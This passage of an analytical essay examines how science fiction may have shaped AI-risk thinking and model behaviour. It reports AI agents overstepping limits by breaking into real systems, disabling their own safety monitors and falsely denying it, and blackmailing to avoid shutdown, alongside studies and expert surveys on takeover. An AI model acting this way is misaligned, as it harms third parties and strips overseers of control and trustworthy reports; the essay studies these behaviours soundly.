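In Jones's novel *Colossus*, the American and Soviet defence computers discover each other, insist on a connection, and take control of the world together. Good had predicted something similar four years earlier. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two machines, these might meet at a "summit conference", perhaps by satellite, and decide to join into one. He thought this a possible route to world government and seems to have found it funny. Jones may have read Good, or both may simply have been thinking about the Cold War, but Good did not get the idea from this novel.

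Two shortened quotations make fiction look less important than it was, and anyone who knows Turing and Good only through quotations will underestimate how openly they acknowledged it. Muehlhauser cuts off Turing's sentence about machines taking control just before it mentions *Erewhon*. Vinge, though a novelist himself, replaces Good's lines about taking science fiction seriously with an ellipsis when he quotes him in 1993. Both were probably only saving space. James Barrat, in a book extract that Gizmodo published, complains that later writers almost always drop Good's condition about docility as well.

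A reader commented under the timeline that it was "cherry picked" because it left out the many qualified people who doubted that AI would improve itself explosively or become a menace. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993. The reader answered that people rarely criticise an idea until it becomes popular, so a lack of critics doesn't mean that everyone agreed.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had discussed, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. Muehlhauser's timeline omits both the refutation and the Wiener article that provoked it, so the charge that the timeline is one-sided is partly right. However, Muehlhauser called the list incomplete and set out to record new ideas rather than evaluate them.

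For the question of influence, a different kind of selection matters more. Muehlhauser picked stories because they resemble what researchers came to believe. Suppose that novelists and screenwriters had published 1,000 stories about thinking machines, and that each had a 0.5% chance of containing something that a reader in 2012 would recognise as a treacherous turn. The chance of finding at least one is

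$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.99.$$

A match between fiction and researchers' threat models was almost certain even if no researcher had ever read a novel. When a reader suggested adding *The Terminator* to Muehlhauser's record of who came first with each idea, he declined because the film introduced no important new idea. That makes sense for such a record, but a test of influence would need to choose works by how many people had seen or read them. Nearly everyone has seen *The Terminator*, so it has had far more opportunity to affect researchers than *The Adolescence of P-1*.

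Muehlhauser also said in the comments that he had found no good ideas in the old literature that he hadn't already met elsewhere. Either the early ideas had all been passed on, or later researchers had worked them out again. The timeline doesn't show which happened, because it lists dates and resemblances but rarely records who read whom.

### The Extropian mailing list

Letters and conversations would be better evidence, and some survive. The Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, started a mailing list in 1991. According to Muehlhauser, many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed first came up there. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private. A public copy of the archive starts in 1996, so it leaves out the first five years, when a remark about a novel might have been most revealing.

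A later exchange shows that the revolt framing also appeared among the enthusiasts themselves. On 17 February 2002, a subscriber called Zero Powers imagined a self-aware AI wondering how to improve its position. It could go on wasting its resources serving its "stupid meat-puppet creators", serve them part of the time, or decide it no longer needed them and pursue its own ends. He asked how anyone would prevent the AI from asking itself that question. Yudkowsky (2002) assumed that most regulars had heard his answer in "the last iteration of the Friendliness Wars", and only referred newcomers to *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length case against importing human motives into machines.

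The AI Zero Powers describes has contempt for its makers, regards service as a waste, and has purposes that nobody gave it. He names no story, so he may have got the idea from films, history or his own job. But the exchange shows that Yudkowsky was answering both Hollywood and people he knew, and that he had done so often enough to be tired of it. By 2010 the Singularity Institute was describing itself as interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

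People who argue against a story can still adopt its question. In stories about revolt, the question is what a machine will want and whether it will turn on its makers. Yudkowsky rejected the usual answer but still focused on a single powerful machine and its motives. That focus may have made it harder to notice dangers that don't depend on a machine wanting anything in particular, such as the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If the stories did shape his focus, that would be a real influence, but it is difficult to prove because his interest in designing minds would have led him to ask about motives anyway.

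Academic papers also still attribute human motives to AI. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that anthropomorphic ideas prevail. Some papers tie the loss of control to consciousness or sentience, and one expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", a description that could also fit Radius, the rebel robot in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* The review does not trace where such ideas come from, though it suggests that Turing's imitation game, which had machines compete with people from the beginning, helped set the pattern. The review searched only journals, so it excluded the blogs, books and institute reports in which much of the early work on AI safety appeared.

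### Researchers on their own reading

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading and combined the answers with existing evidence. They found that literature plays a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, communication, ethical thinking, and imagining the futures that research might lead to.

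*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction's influence on researchers. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made one team want a cooler interface, though it did not give them their research idea. A researcher who works on recognising emotions learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie. Another wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories. One major research centre named two of its common rooms after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she should read them.

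Dillon considers it very rare for a story to inspire a specific invention, and the claimed cases are often apocryphal. People say that Clarke invented the communications satellite in a story, but he proposed it in a letter to a technical magazine. In a real example, Minsky spent six months trying unsuccessfully to build a space elevator like the one in a Clarke novel.

When the interviewees talked about possible futures, they mentioned Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines and people get along very well, Kim Stanley Robinson's books about settling Mars, and the Bloomsbury group as a model for life without work. They also mentioned *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, sometimes as influences, but also as stories they had to deal with when explaining their work to the public. This mix of stories could as easily have reassured the researchers as given them a threat model.

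Fiction's influence on careers may matter more than any borrowed plot. If Asimov's readers were more likely than other people to become roboticists, the field would contain many people who already thought of a robot's obedience as an engineering problem, even if none of them took an argument from him. Dillon also worries that the stories the interviewees shared, which were mainly by white Anglo-American men, might keep some people out of the field.

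Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard present their findings as preliminary. Twenty volunteers from one country can show what kinds of influence exist, but not how common they are. The volunteers were also AI researchers in general, and few of them may have had a threat model. Finally, people can remember which book made them want to build robots much more easily than they can judge whether they would have worried about the robots' goals without it.

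## What the behaviour of AI systems shows about motive

Language models train on many of the novels and film plots that AI researchers grew up with, and on the researchers' warnings about AI. When such a model acts against its makers' wishes, it might resent them, as the robot Radius does in *R.U.R.* It might only be pursuing the task it was given, like Omohundro's chess robot. Or it might be behaving as it has learned that AIs behave, because so much human writing about AI describes systems that go wrong.

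Until recently, most of the evidence came from laboratory exercises. In 2026, AI agents (programs that work through long tasks without a person directing each step) broke into real organisations' computers and switched off their owners' safety monitors. The developers investigated and published their findings.

### What each motive predicts

Any of these motives could make the kitchen robot lock the door, so the act alone is weak evidence for any one of them. Who got hurt and what made the behaviour stop are better evidence.

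| Motive | Who gets hurt | When it stops | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resentment | Mainly the makers, or whoever gives the orders | Not simply because the task is over | Better treatment, or freedom |
| Pursuit of a task | Whoever is in the way | When the task is done, or a harmless method is easier | A different goal, or limits that count as part of the goal |
| Imitation of stories | Whoever the plot calls for | When the situation no longer resembles a story | A different name, setting or set of training texts |

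The predictions are less clear-cut than they look in the table. A resentful machine that was clever enough to hide its resentment would behave perfectly until it could win. A reward-seeking model would look like one pursuing a task. Imitation overlaps with resentment and task pursuit, since fictional AIs usually have either a grievance or a mission. A model that imitated HAL would defend its mission and look much like the chess robot. So imitation is partly an explanation of where a motive comes from.

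### Claude's break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

The incidents harmed third parties. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Another broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It attributes the incidents to "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task,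 and "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence to justify continuing.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put harmful software in a public repository and used credentials leaked from a security firm to enter the firm's database. The model kept writing that the internet was a simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in about 1% of its steps.

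Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. Only telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet made it drop its original route every time, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

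A reminder that only certain systems were part of the exercise also worked at first. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since. A grudge doesn't explain this well, because a servant that hated taking orders would have little reason to obey this one. Omohundro's account doesn't quite fit either, because his chess robot's calculation would give the same answer three moves later. Anthropic calls the pattern a "momentum effect", and it looks more like habit than calculation. Language models learn to continue a text the way it has been going, and by then most of the text recorded the model's own attack.

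This behaviour can occur without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

### OpenAI's disabled monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases that come closer to the plot of a revolt, because its agents interfered with the tools people use to monitor them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had told one agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system. During a later repair, the agent treated this instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program to a new setup and removed its monitor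 to make the program match an example, then told the user it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

OpenAI suggested that its agents might have disabled their safety monitors out of "benign" over-persistence, meaning that they were too determined to finish the job, but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, and had not yet determined whether the cause was overzealous obedience or a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

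Counting the cases in which agents remove monitors won't show whether they do it out of carelessness, because agents also wrongly remove components that have nothing to do with safety. The two rates need to be compared across similar jobs. If agents wrongly removed 2% of all components and 2% of monitors, the cause would be carelessness. If they removed 10% of monitors but only 2% of other components, something about monitors would be making agents more likely to remove them. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, and this comparison would be a sensible part of them.

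The false denial looks worse than the removal, but it doesn't show the agent's motive. A conspirator would deny what it had done, and so might an agent that had learned to report clean results or had lost track of its own changes.

Persistence had already caused trouble in a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, which suggests how valuable persistence can be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, explains that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and that it did not give up when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted.

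The effect of those opportunities can be large. Suppose that the chance of a serious unwanted action is one in 10,000 at each step. In a ten-step task the risk is about 0.1%. The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 steps, and over that many the risk is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1881}\approx 0.17.$$

A company that gave its models longer tasks would therefore see many more incidents even if nothing about the models' motives had changed.

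### What a transcript cannot settle

In its first account of its incidents, in July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when the only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

Investigators can also stop a replay and question the model, but its answers depend on how they phrase the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. Anthropic also has tools that translate a model's internal activity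 into words, but the translations can contain made-up details.

The exercises were also a poor test for resentment, because each one instructed a model to break into something, and following that instruction reveals little about whether the model resents its makers. A better test would give a model an easy chance to hurt its makers in a way that didn't help with its task. Nobody designed these exercises to do that.

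Developers also have an interest in how the public reads such incidents, and "reckless" is less frightening than "rebellious". Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript and given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. This should help with bias, though METR will also find it hard to infer motives from what a model writes. The reports are good evidence against an open grudge that a model acts on whenever it can, but they do little to rule out a hidden one, which would leave much the same transcripts.

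### How a story could become conduct

Some researchers worry that stories teach models to misbehave. A model that learns to predict human writing also learns what ships' computers in stories do when the crew is about to switch them off. Developers then turn this model into an assistant, partly by training it further and partly by telling it that it is an AI. The model still produces what an AI character would plausibly do next, but it now has tools, so when it predicts an action it also takes that action.

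If $k$ stands for each kind of AI character the model has learned, then roughly

$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{AI}) = \sum_k P(\text{action}\mid k)\,P(k\mid\text{AI}).$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model plays a rogue that would resist shutdown 90% of the time, and a 70% chance that it plays a loyal servant that would resist 5% of the time. It will resist about 30% of the time, even if nobody gives it a reason to. Changing what it reads could change how likely it is to play each character.

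In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment". Misalignment is AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as one of several ways an AI might turn against people. Another was that a model might conclude it was playing a video game, which seems more plausible after Mythos 5.

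Someone who doubts the worry can reply that a capable model with a goal could work out for itself that it should avoid being switched off, as Omohundro argued, even if nobody had ever written a novel about robots. It is difficult to tell whether a model reasoned its way to this behaviour or learned it from text, because models also train on Omohundro's argument. Experiments that change the training text can at least show whether the text affects behaviour.

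### Training models on good and bad AIs

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models from scratch on text that differed mainly in what it contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains like HAL. Others were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved either badly or well. Other language models wrote these nearly 15 million documents as research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and film summaries.

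Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of questions, each describing a situation with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Some questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered situations similar to these. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the remaining questions, which came from textbooks. The last column shows the results on the article and podcast questions after all the models had received the same further training as assistants and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

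| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added bad AIs, throughout training | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added bad AIs, only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Added good AIs, throughout training | 9% | 6% | 9% |

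The training text clearly affects which option a model prefers, but the scores have to be compared with 50%. Each question has two options, and the researchers averaged over both orders, so a model that ignored the content would score 50%. The models that read ordinary text or bad-AI documents throughout training had almost no preference. The model that read about bad AIs at the very end of training developed a real preference for the bad option, and the one that read about good AIs developed a strong preference for the good one.

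Surprisingly, the model whose training included text about bad AIs throughout behaved better after assistant training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier for later training to target. If so, removing every story about an evil computer from the training text might be a mistake, and the timing of such stories may matter more than their number.

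The experiment also can't show how much of the effect comes from fiction, because the filter removed novels, news and technical papers together. The AI safety literature contains many descriptions of machines that deceive their makers. If descriptions of bad AIs teach models to behave badly, a careful paper about deceptive AI might do as much harm as *2001*.

Stories did badly when Tice and colleagues tried them alone. They rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also had thousands of new stories written about a virtuous figure with a made-up name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. This could be because most of a novel is about things other than the AI, because the models were too small to apply a lesson from one setting to a very different one, or because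 the documents resembled the test.

The personality test that Tice and colleagues gave the models bears directly on resentment because it includes questions about revenge, such as whether a user may destroy a rival's business as payback. A model trained on text about AIs that deceive people and seize power, with other discussion of AI filtered out, scored lowest of all on the hostile traits, so that text did not make it vindictive. The models hardly differed on broader personality traits.

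These results all come from small models, each trained once and tested on multiple-choice questions. The models couldn't carry out long tasks, and their later training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use heavily. Training on text about good AIs also did not protect models against a separate problem, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

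### Blackmail and better stories

Anthropic's researchers used larger models and a more dramatic test. In 2025 the company had reported that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario. The model learns from company emails that the engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The set-up resembles a film, and a member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a fair aim for a demonstration, but the drama makes the test worse at revealing motive, because a model that imitates stories will do so most when its situation seems like a story.

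Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic had caused such behaviour by rewarding it accidentally, or whether it had spread from unrelated parts of the training. They concluded that the main reason was that safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chats, so a model that had tools and had to act on its own fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

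Some of their evidence suggests that the models are imitating stories. In a similar test, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage research, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. A machine that was only protecting its goal, like Omohundro's chess robot, would have no reason to act differently under another name. But the misbehaviour was still quite common under the name Claude, and the reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote from a typical blackmailer is almost word for word Omohundro's. The model expresses no anger at the engineer, and decides to use the affair because it can't achieve its goal of serving American interests once it is shut down.

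Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AIs that, unlike the robots in *R.U.R.*, behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. Many described how a character with good "mental health" sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism and stays calm in ordinary difficult conversations.

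It is unclear why stories helped here but had so little effect in the study by Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were much more capable, and its stories explained why the characters acted as they did. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind AIs might have worked as well.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very like the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, reduced misbehaviour equally well. Only the advice set also improved the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour. A developer could therefore nearly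 eliminate blackmail in the blackmail test and still know very little about what the model would do elsewhere.

Even after training on Claude's constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. The training seems to have taught the models a good deal about a character called Claude without fully turning them into that character.

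Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Anthropic's phrase was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which covers far more than novels. Kutasov and colleagues showed that better stories reduce blackmail, but that doesn't prove that science fiction caused it. They did not train a model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail disappeared.

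### Rules from 824 works of fiction

Fiction also contains many warnings, and a model could learn from those instead. In *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Pierre Sermanet, Anirudha Majumdar and Vikas Sindhwani had a language model recall important decisions made by AIs or robots in 824 films, series, novels and science books. They generated thousands of dilemmas from these, each with the decision from the story and some alternatives, and asked people to judge a sample of the answers.

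The fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgement only 21% of the time. A current language model agreed 79% of the time, and 96% when given rules derived from the same stories. A model that copied the fictional machines would have done far worse. But when the model had no rules and was given a prompt meant to lead it astray, its agreement dropped to 23%, about as low as the fictional machines'.

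These are answers to questions about what a robot should do, and a model that answers them well may still act badly. The blackmailing model, for example, went ahead after noting that its plan could count as blackmail.

### Rebellion without resentment

The incidents of 2026 are consistent with Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that AIs would lack the resentment that drives human rebels. The agents harmed strangers, justified their actions by citing their tasks, and sometimes stopped when the instruction to stop was clear enough.

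His conclusion that a dangerous AI does not rebel is less secure, because a model could imitate a rebel without resenting anything, and the people affected would have good reason to call that a rebellion.

So far, the evidence that AI systems imitate fiction comes from staged tests and small models, and the real incidents look different. If imitation were their main cause, we would expect them to occur mostly in situations that resemble a story, such as a threatened shutdown or a cruel owner, but the OpenAI agents were repairing a testing system and moving a program. Imitation could still play some part, since a model may have learned from fiction the general idea that AIs get around their overseers. However, the aim of finishing the task explains these cases at least as well.

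Using a different name in the scenario was enough to change how often Claude misbehaved, so rebellion by imitation is probably easy to set off by accident, but also easier to prevent than the chess robot's kind of rebellion.

Developers can't solve the problem just by choosing better novels, because fiction is no longer the only source of the material. Future models may well train on factual news reports about the agents that broke into companies and switched off their monitors. Tice and colleagues suggest adding many examples of good conduct, putting bad examples in context, and filtering out only the most harmful. Their results suggest that the timing of these examples in training will matter.

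## Sudden takeover or gradual dependence: what researchers expect

People could lose control of AI within hours or over decades, and the incidents of 2026 don't show which is more likely. In the sudden version, one or more AI systems seize power before anyone can react. In the gradual version, which Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people slowly lose influence. The two call for different safeguards. A company can test a model for a willingness to seize power, but no test of a single model would reveal that a country's people have lost the ability to govern themselves. Researchers have asked experts several times which dangers they expect, and the answers have not clearly favoured one.

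### Christiano's whimper and bang

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, and described two other ways things might go wrong.

One scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", is slow. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, so companies and governments use it for that. But it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to make people feel well informed than to inform them. For a while the measure and the real outcome improve together, and most people are pleased. As the systems get better at improving the measures, human judgement has less and less effect on where society goes.

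His other failure scenario ends suddenly. Training accidentally produces systems that seek influence, and they perform well in training because that is how they gain it. They are helpful as long as this serves that goal, and they gradually come to run much of the economy. Then, during the disruption caused by a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster, some systems stop cooperating and others follow. People cannot recover because too much depends on the machines.

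A sudden takeover also requires years of growing dependence. If the family that forgot how to cook wakes up to find that the robot has locked the kitchen, the lockout is sudden, but it is a disaster only because the family has relied on the robot for the previous fifteen years. One could reasonably describe this loss of control as either sudden or gradual.

### The 2021 survey

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett turned both of Christiano's failures into answer options for their *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and then say how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

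- a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- several AI systems that accidentally acquired influence-seeking goals come to control the world (Christiano's bang)
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future (his whimper)
- AI brings about or worsens a war between people
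- somebody deliberately misuses AI
- something else.

On average, respondents spread their probability fairly evenly across the named scenarios, but individuals disagreed widely, and most had little confidence in their answers. They also gave substantial probability to "something else", which suggests the list left out much of what they feared.

These are conditional probabilities, so they don't show how worried anybody was. Suppose one researcher thinks an existential catastrophe from AI has a 1% chance and attributes half of that to gradual loss. Another thinks it has a 50% chance and attributes a tenth of that to gradual loss. Their overall estimates for gradual loss are

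$$0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05.$$

The second researcher is ten times as worried about gradual loss, but looks far less worried in the survey.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The respondents were judging systems that did not yet exist, before the public had used a capable chatbot. They also belonged to a small field in which many people had read the same few texts. Three of the five named options came from a book and an essay well known in the field, so an even split among such options may partly reflect what the respondents had read.

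### Thousands of AI researchers

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They contacted researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15%, or 2,778 people, responded.

The best-known result is a median estimate of 5% that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The estimate doesn't show whether respondents expect a sudden takeover or gradual dependence, because the wording covers both a massacre and a comfortable decline. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcomes resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely from one particular cause than from any cause, so the wording, or chance differences between the groups,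 doubled the estimate.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as faked videos, came first, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion, dangerous groups making powerful weapons, authoritarian control and worsening inequality followed, all above 70%. The scenarios closest to takeover and dependence ranked lower:

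- **Takeover.** A powerful AI whose makers set its goals badly causes a catastrophe, for instance by developing and using weapons.
- **Dependence.** Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless.
- **Loss of purpose.** Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives.

Another option described AI systems with the wrong goals that become very powerful and reduce the role of people in decisions. Respondents could have chosen it whether they pictured a sudden takeover or gradual dependence on AI.

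### A Delphi study of 272 experts

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers in financial services and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

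For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

Two of the risks are closely related to the dispute about pace. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people delegating key decisions to AI, and AI decisions that reduce human control, which could leave people feeling disempowered or cause them to lose mental abilities. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers systems that act against what their designers or users want, perhaps by deceiving people or seeking power. Of the experts, 127 claimed knowledge of the first risk and 125 of the second.

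The panel estimated about a 17% chance that AI pursuing its own goals would cause a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were added. The table shows the estimates with pragmatic safeguards for this risk and three others that contain parts of one story or the other.

| Risk | Which story it belongs to | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Sudden takeover, but also misuse and accidents | 12% |
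| Power centralisation | Gradual loss, though to other people | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Gradual loss | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Sudden takeover, but also small failures | 9% |
| Loss of human agency | Gradual loss | Between 5% and 10% |

These numbers don't support either side. For the five risks that the panel rated most severe, the margins of error without safeguards were roughly nine to thirteen percentage points wide, so a difference of one or two points means very little. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks led with only 26.8%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

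With safeguards, the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals fell by nearly half, and the estimate for power centralisation fell slightly less, by about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%. The difference is small, but its direction fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that technical fixes to individual AI systems won't stop people from losing influence. Saeri and colleagues cite this argument when explaining why such risks persist. But power centralisation mostly means that some people gain power over others, which could happen while humans as a whole remain in charge.

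### What the experts had in mind

The experts' written reasons show how broad each category was. One expert's example of an AI pursuing its own goal was a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through its list of tasks. Another expected many modest harms from many narrow systems by 2030, rather than one enormous harm from a superintelligence. A third expected AI agents capable of long, sophisticated attacks on vital infrastructure. Some doubted that AI has goals at all. Only the third description is much like a takeover, but the same average includes all of these views.

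Experts' answers about loss of agency were just as mixed. One expert gave it a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment. Another was thinking of people who use AI as a therapist and of suicides linked to this use. Both are serious, but society could reverse the second harm by changing or banning some products.

One expert named both risks among their three greatest worries, and the third was the risk from many AI agents interacting. This expert thought that people would come to depend on millions of agents whose combined behaviour nobody had planned, and would then be unable to "just turn it off". The expert also listed AI pursuing its own goals "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons". Someone with this view can worry about both sudden and gradual loss of control, and dependence makes a sudden loss worse.

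### Why slow harms score low

Several features of the Delphi study probably lowered the ratings for gradual loss. The harm scale had ten categories, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but none for the loss of skills or of the ability to make one's own decisions, so experts had to rate that loss as another type of harm. MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. A rating for loss of agency could therefore reflect financial loss or deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change.

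The five-year limit matters more. Suppose an expert thinks that takeover and gradual loss each have a 20% chance of happening in the next forty years. A takeover could happen in any year with equal probability, but gradual loss would take at least fifteen years to complete. The expert's estimates for the next five years are then

$$\text{takeover: } 20\% \times \frac{5}{40} = 2.5\%, \qquad \text{gradual loss: } 0\%.$$

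This expert considers the two equally likely and would still have to rate only one of them as a danger by 2030.

The ratings for "overreliance and unsafe use", the risk closest to everyday dependence on AI, provide some evidence of this. It came 20th of 24 for severity but eighth among the experts' greatest worries. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing something the scale missed, or that people find risks outside their own field more striking. One expert who chose overreliance explained that it develops silently, reinforces itself and is very hard to undo once institutions have adopted it, concerns that a scale of damage by 2030 doesn't capture well.

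Elon University (2026) collected about 300 pages of essays and comments from experts on how people could stay resilient as AI spreads, and got a very different result. These experts worried most about people losing agency, in everyday choices as well as life-changing ones. A question about resilience draws attention to how people cope, just as a scale that counts deaths draws attention to weapons. The experts were also evenly divided over whether people would be mostly satisfied with AI, mostly dissatisfied or equally both, so many of them did not expect people to experience having less agency as a loss.

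The word "catastrophic" can mislead in the other direction, too. In the Delphi study, a loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose that much in one year of unemployment, even if society was flourishing. A 9% chance of catastrophe is therefore very different from a 9% chance that people permanently lose control.

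### From dependence to permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no probabilities, but it helps explain why experts who seem to disagree may not actually disagree. It divides the path to permanent disempowerment into three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: people transfer important authority to AI, their real influence erodes, and then they lose every realistic way of getting it back.

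Suppose that a researcher considers the transfer 90% likely, erosion 50% likely if the transfer happens, and permanent loss 10% likely if influence erodes. Then

$$P(\text{permanent loss}) = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.045.$$

This researcher would call dependence nearly certain in one survey but would answer 4.5% in a survey about permanent disempowerment. A colleague who agreed about the first two steps but gave the last an 80% chance would answer 36%. They disagree only about whether people could reverse course, and none of the surveys included a separate question about that.

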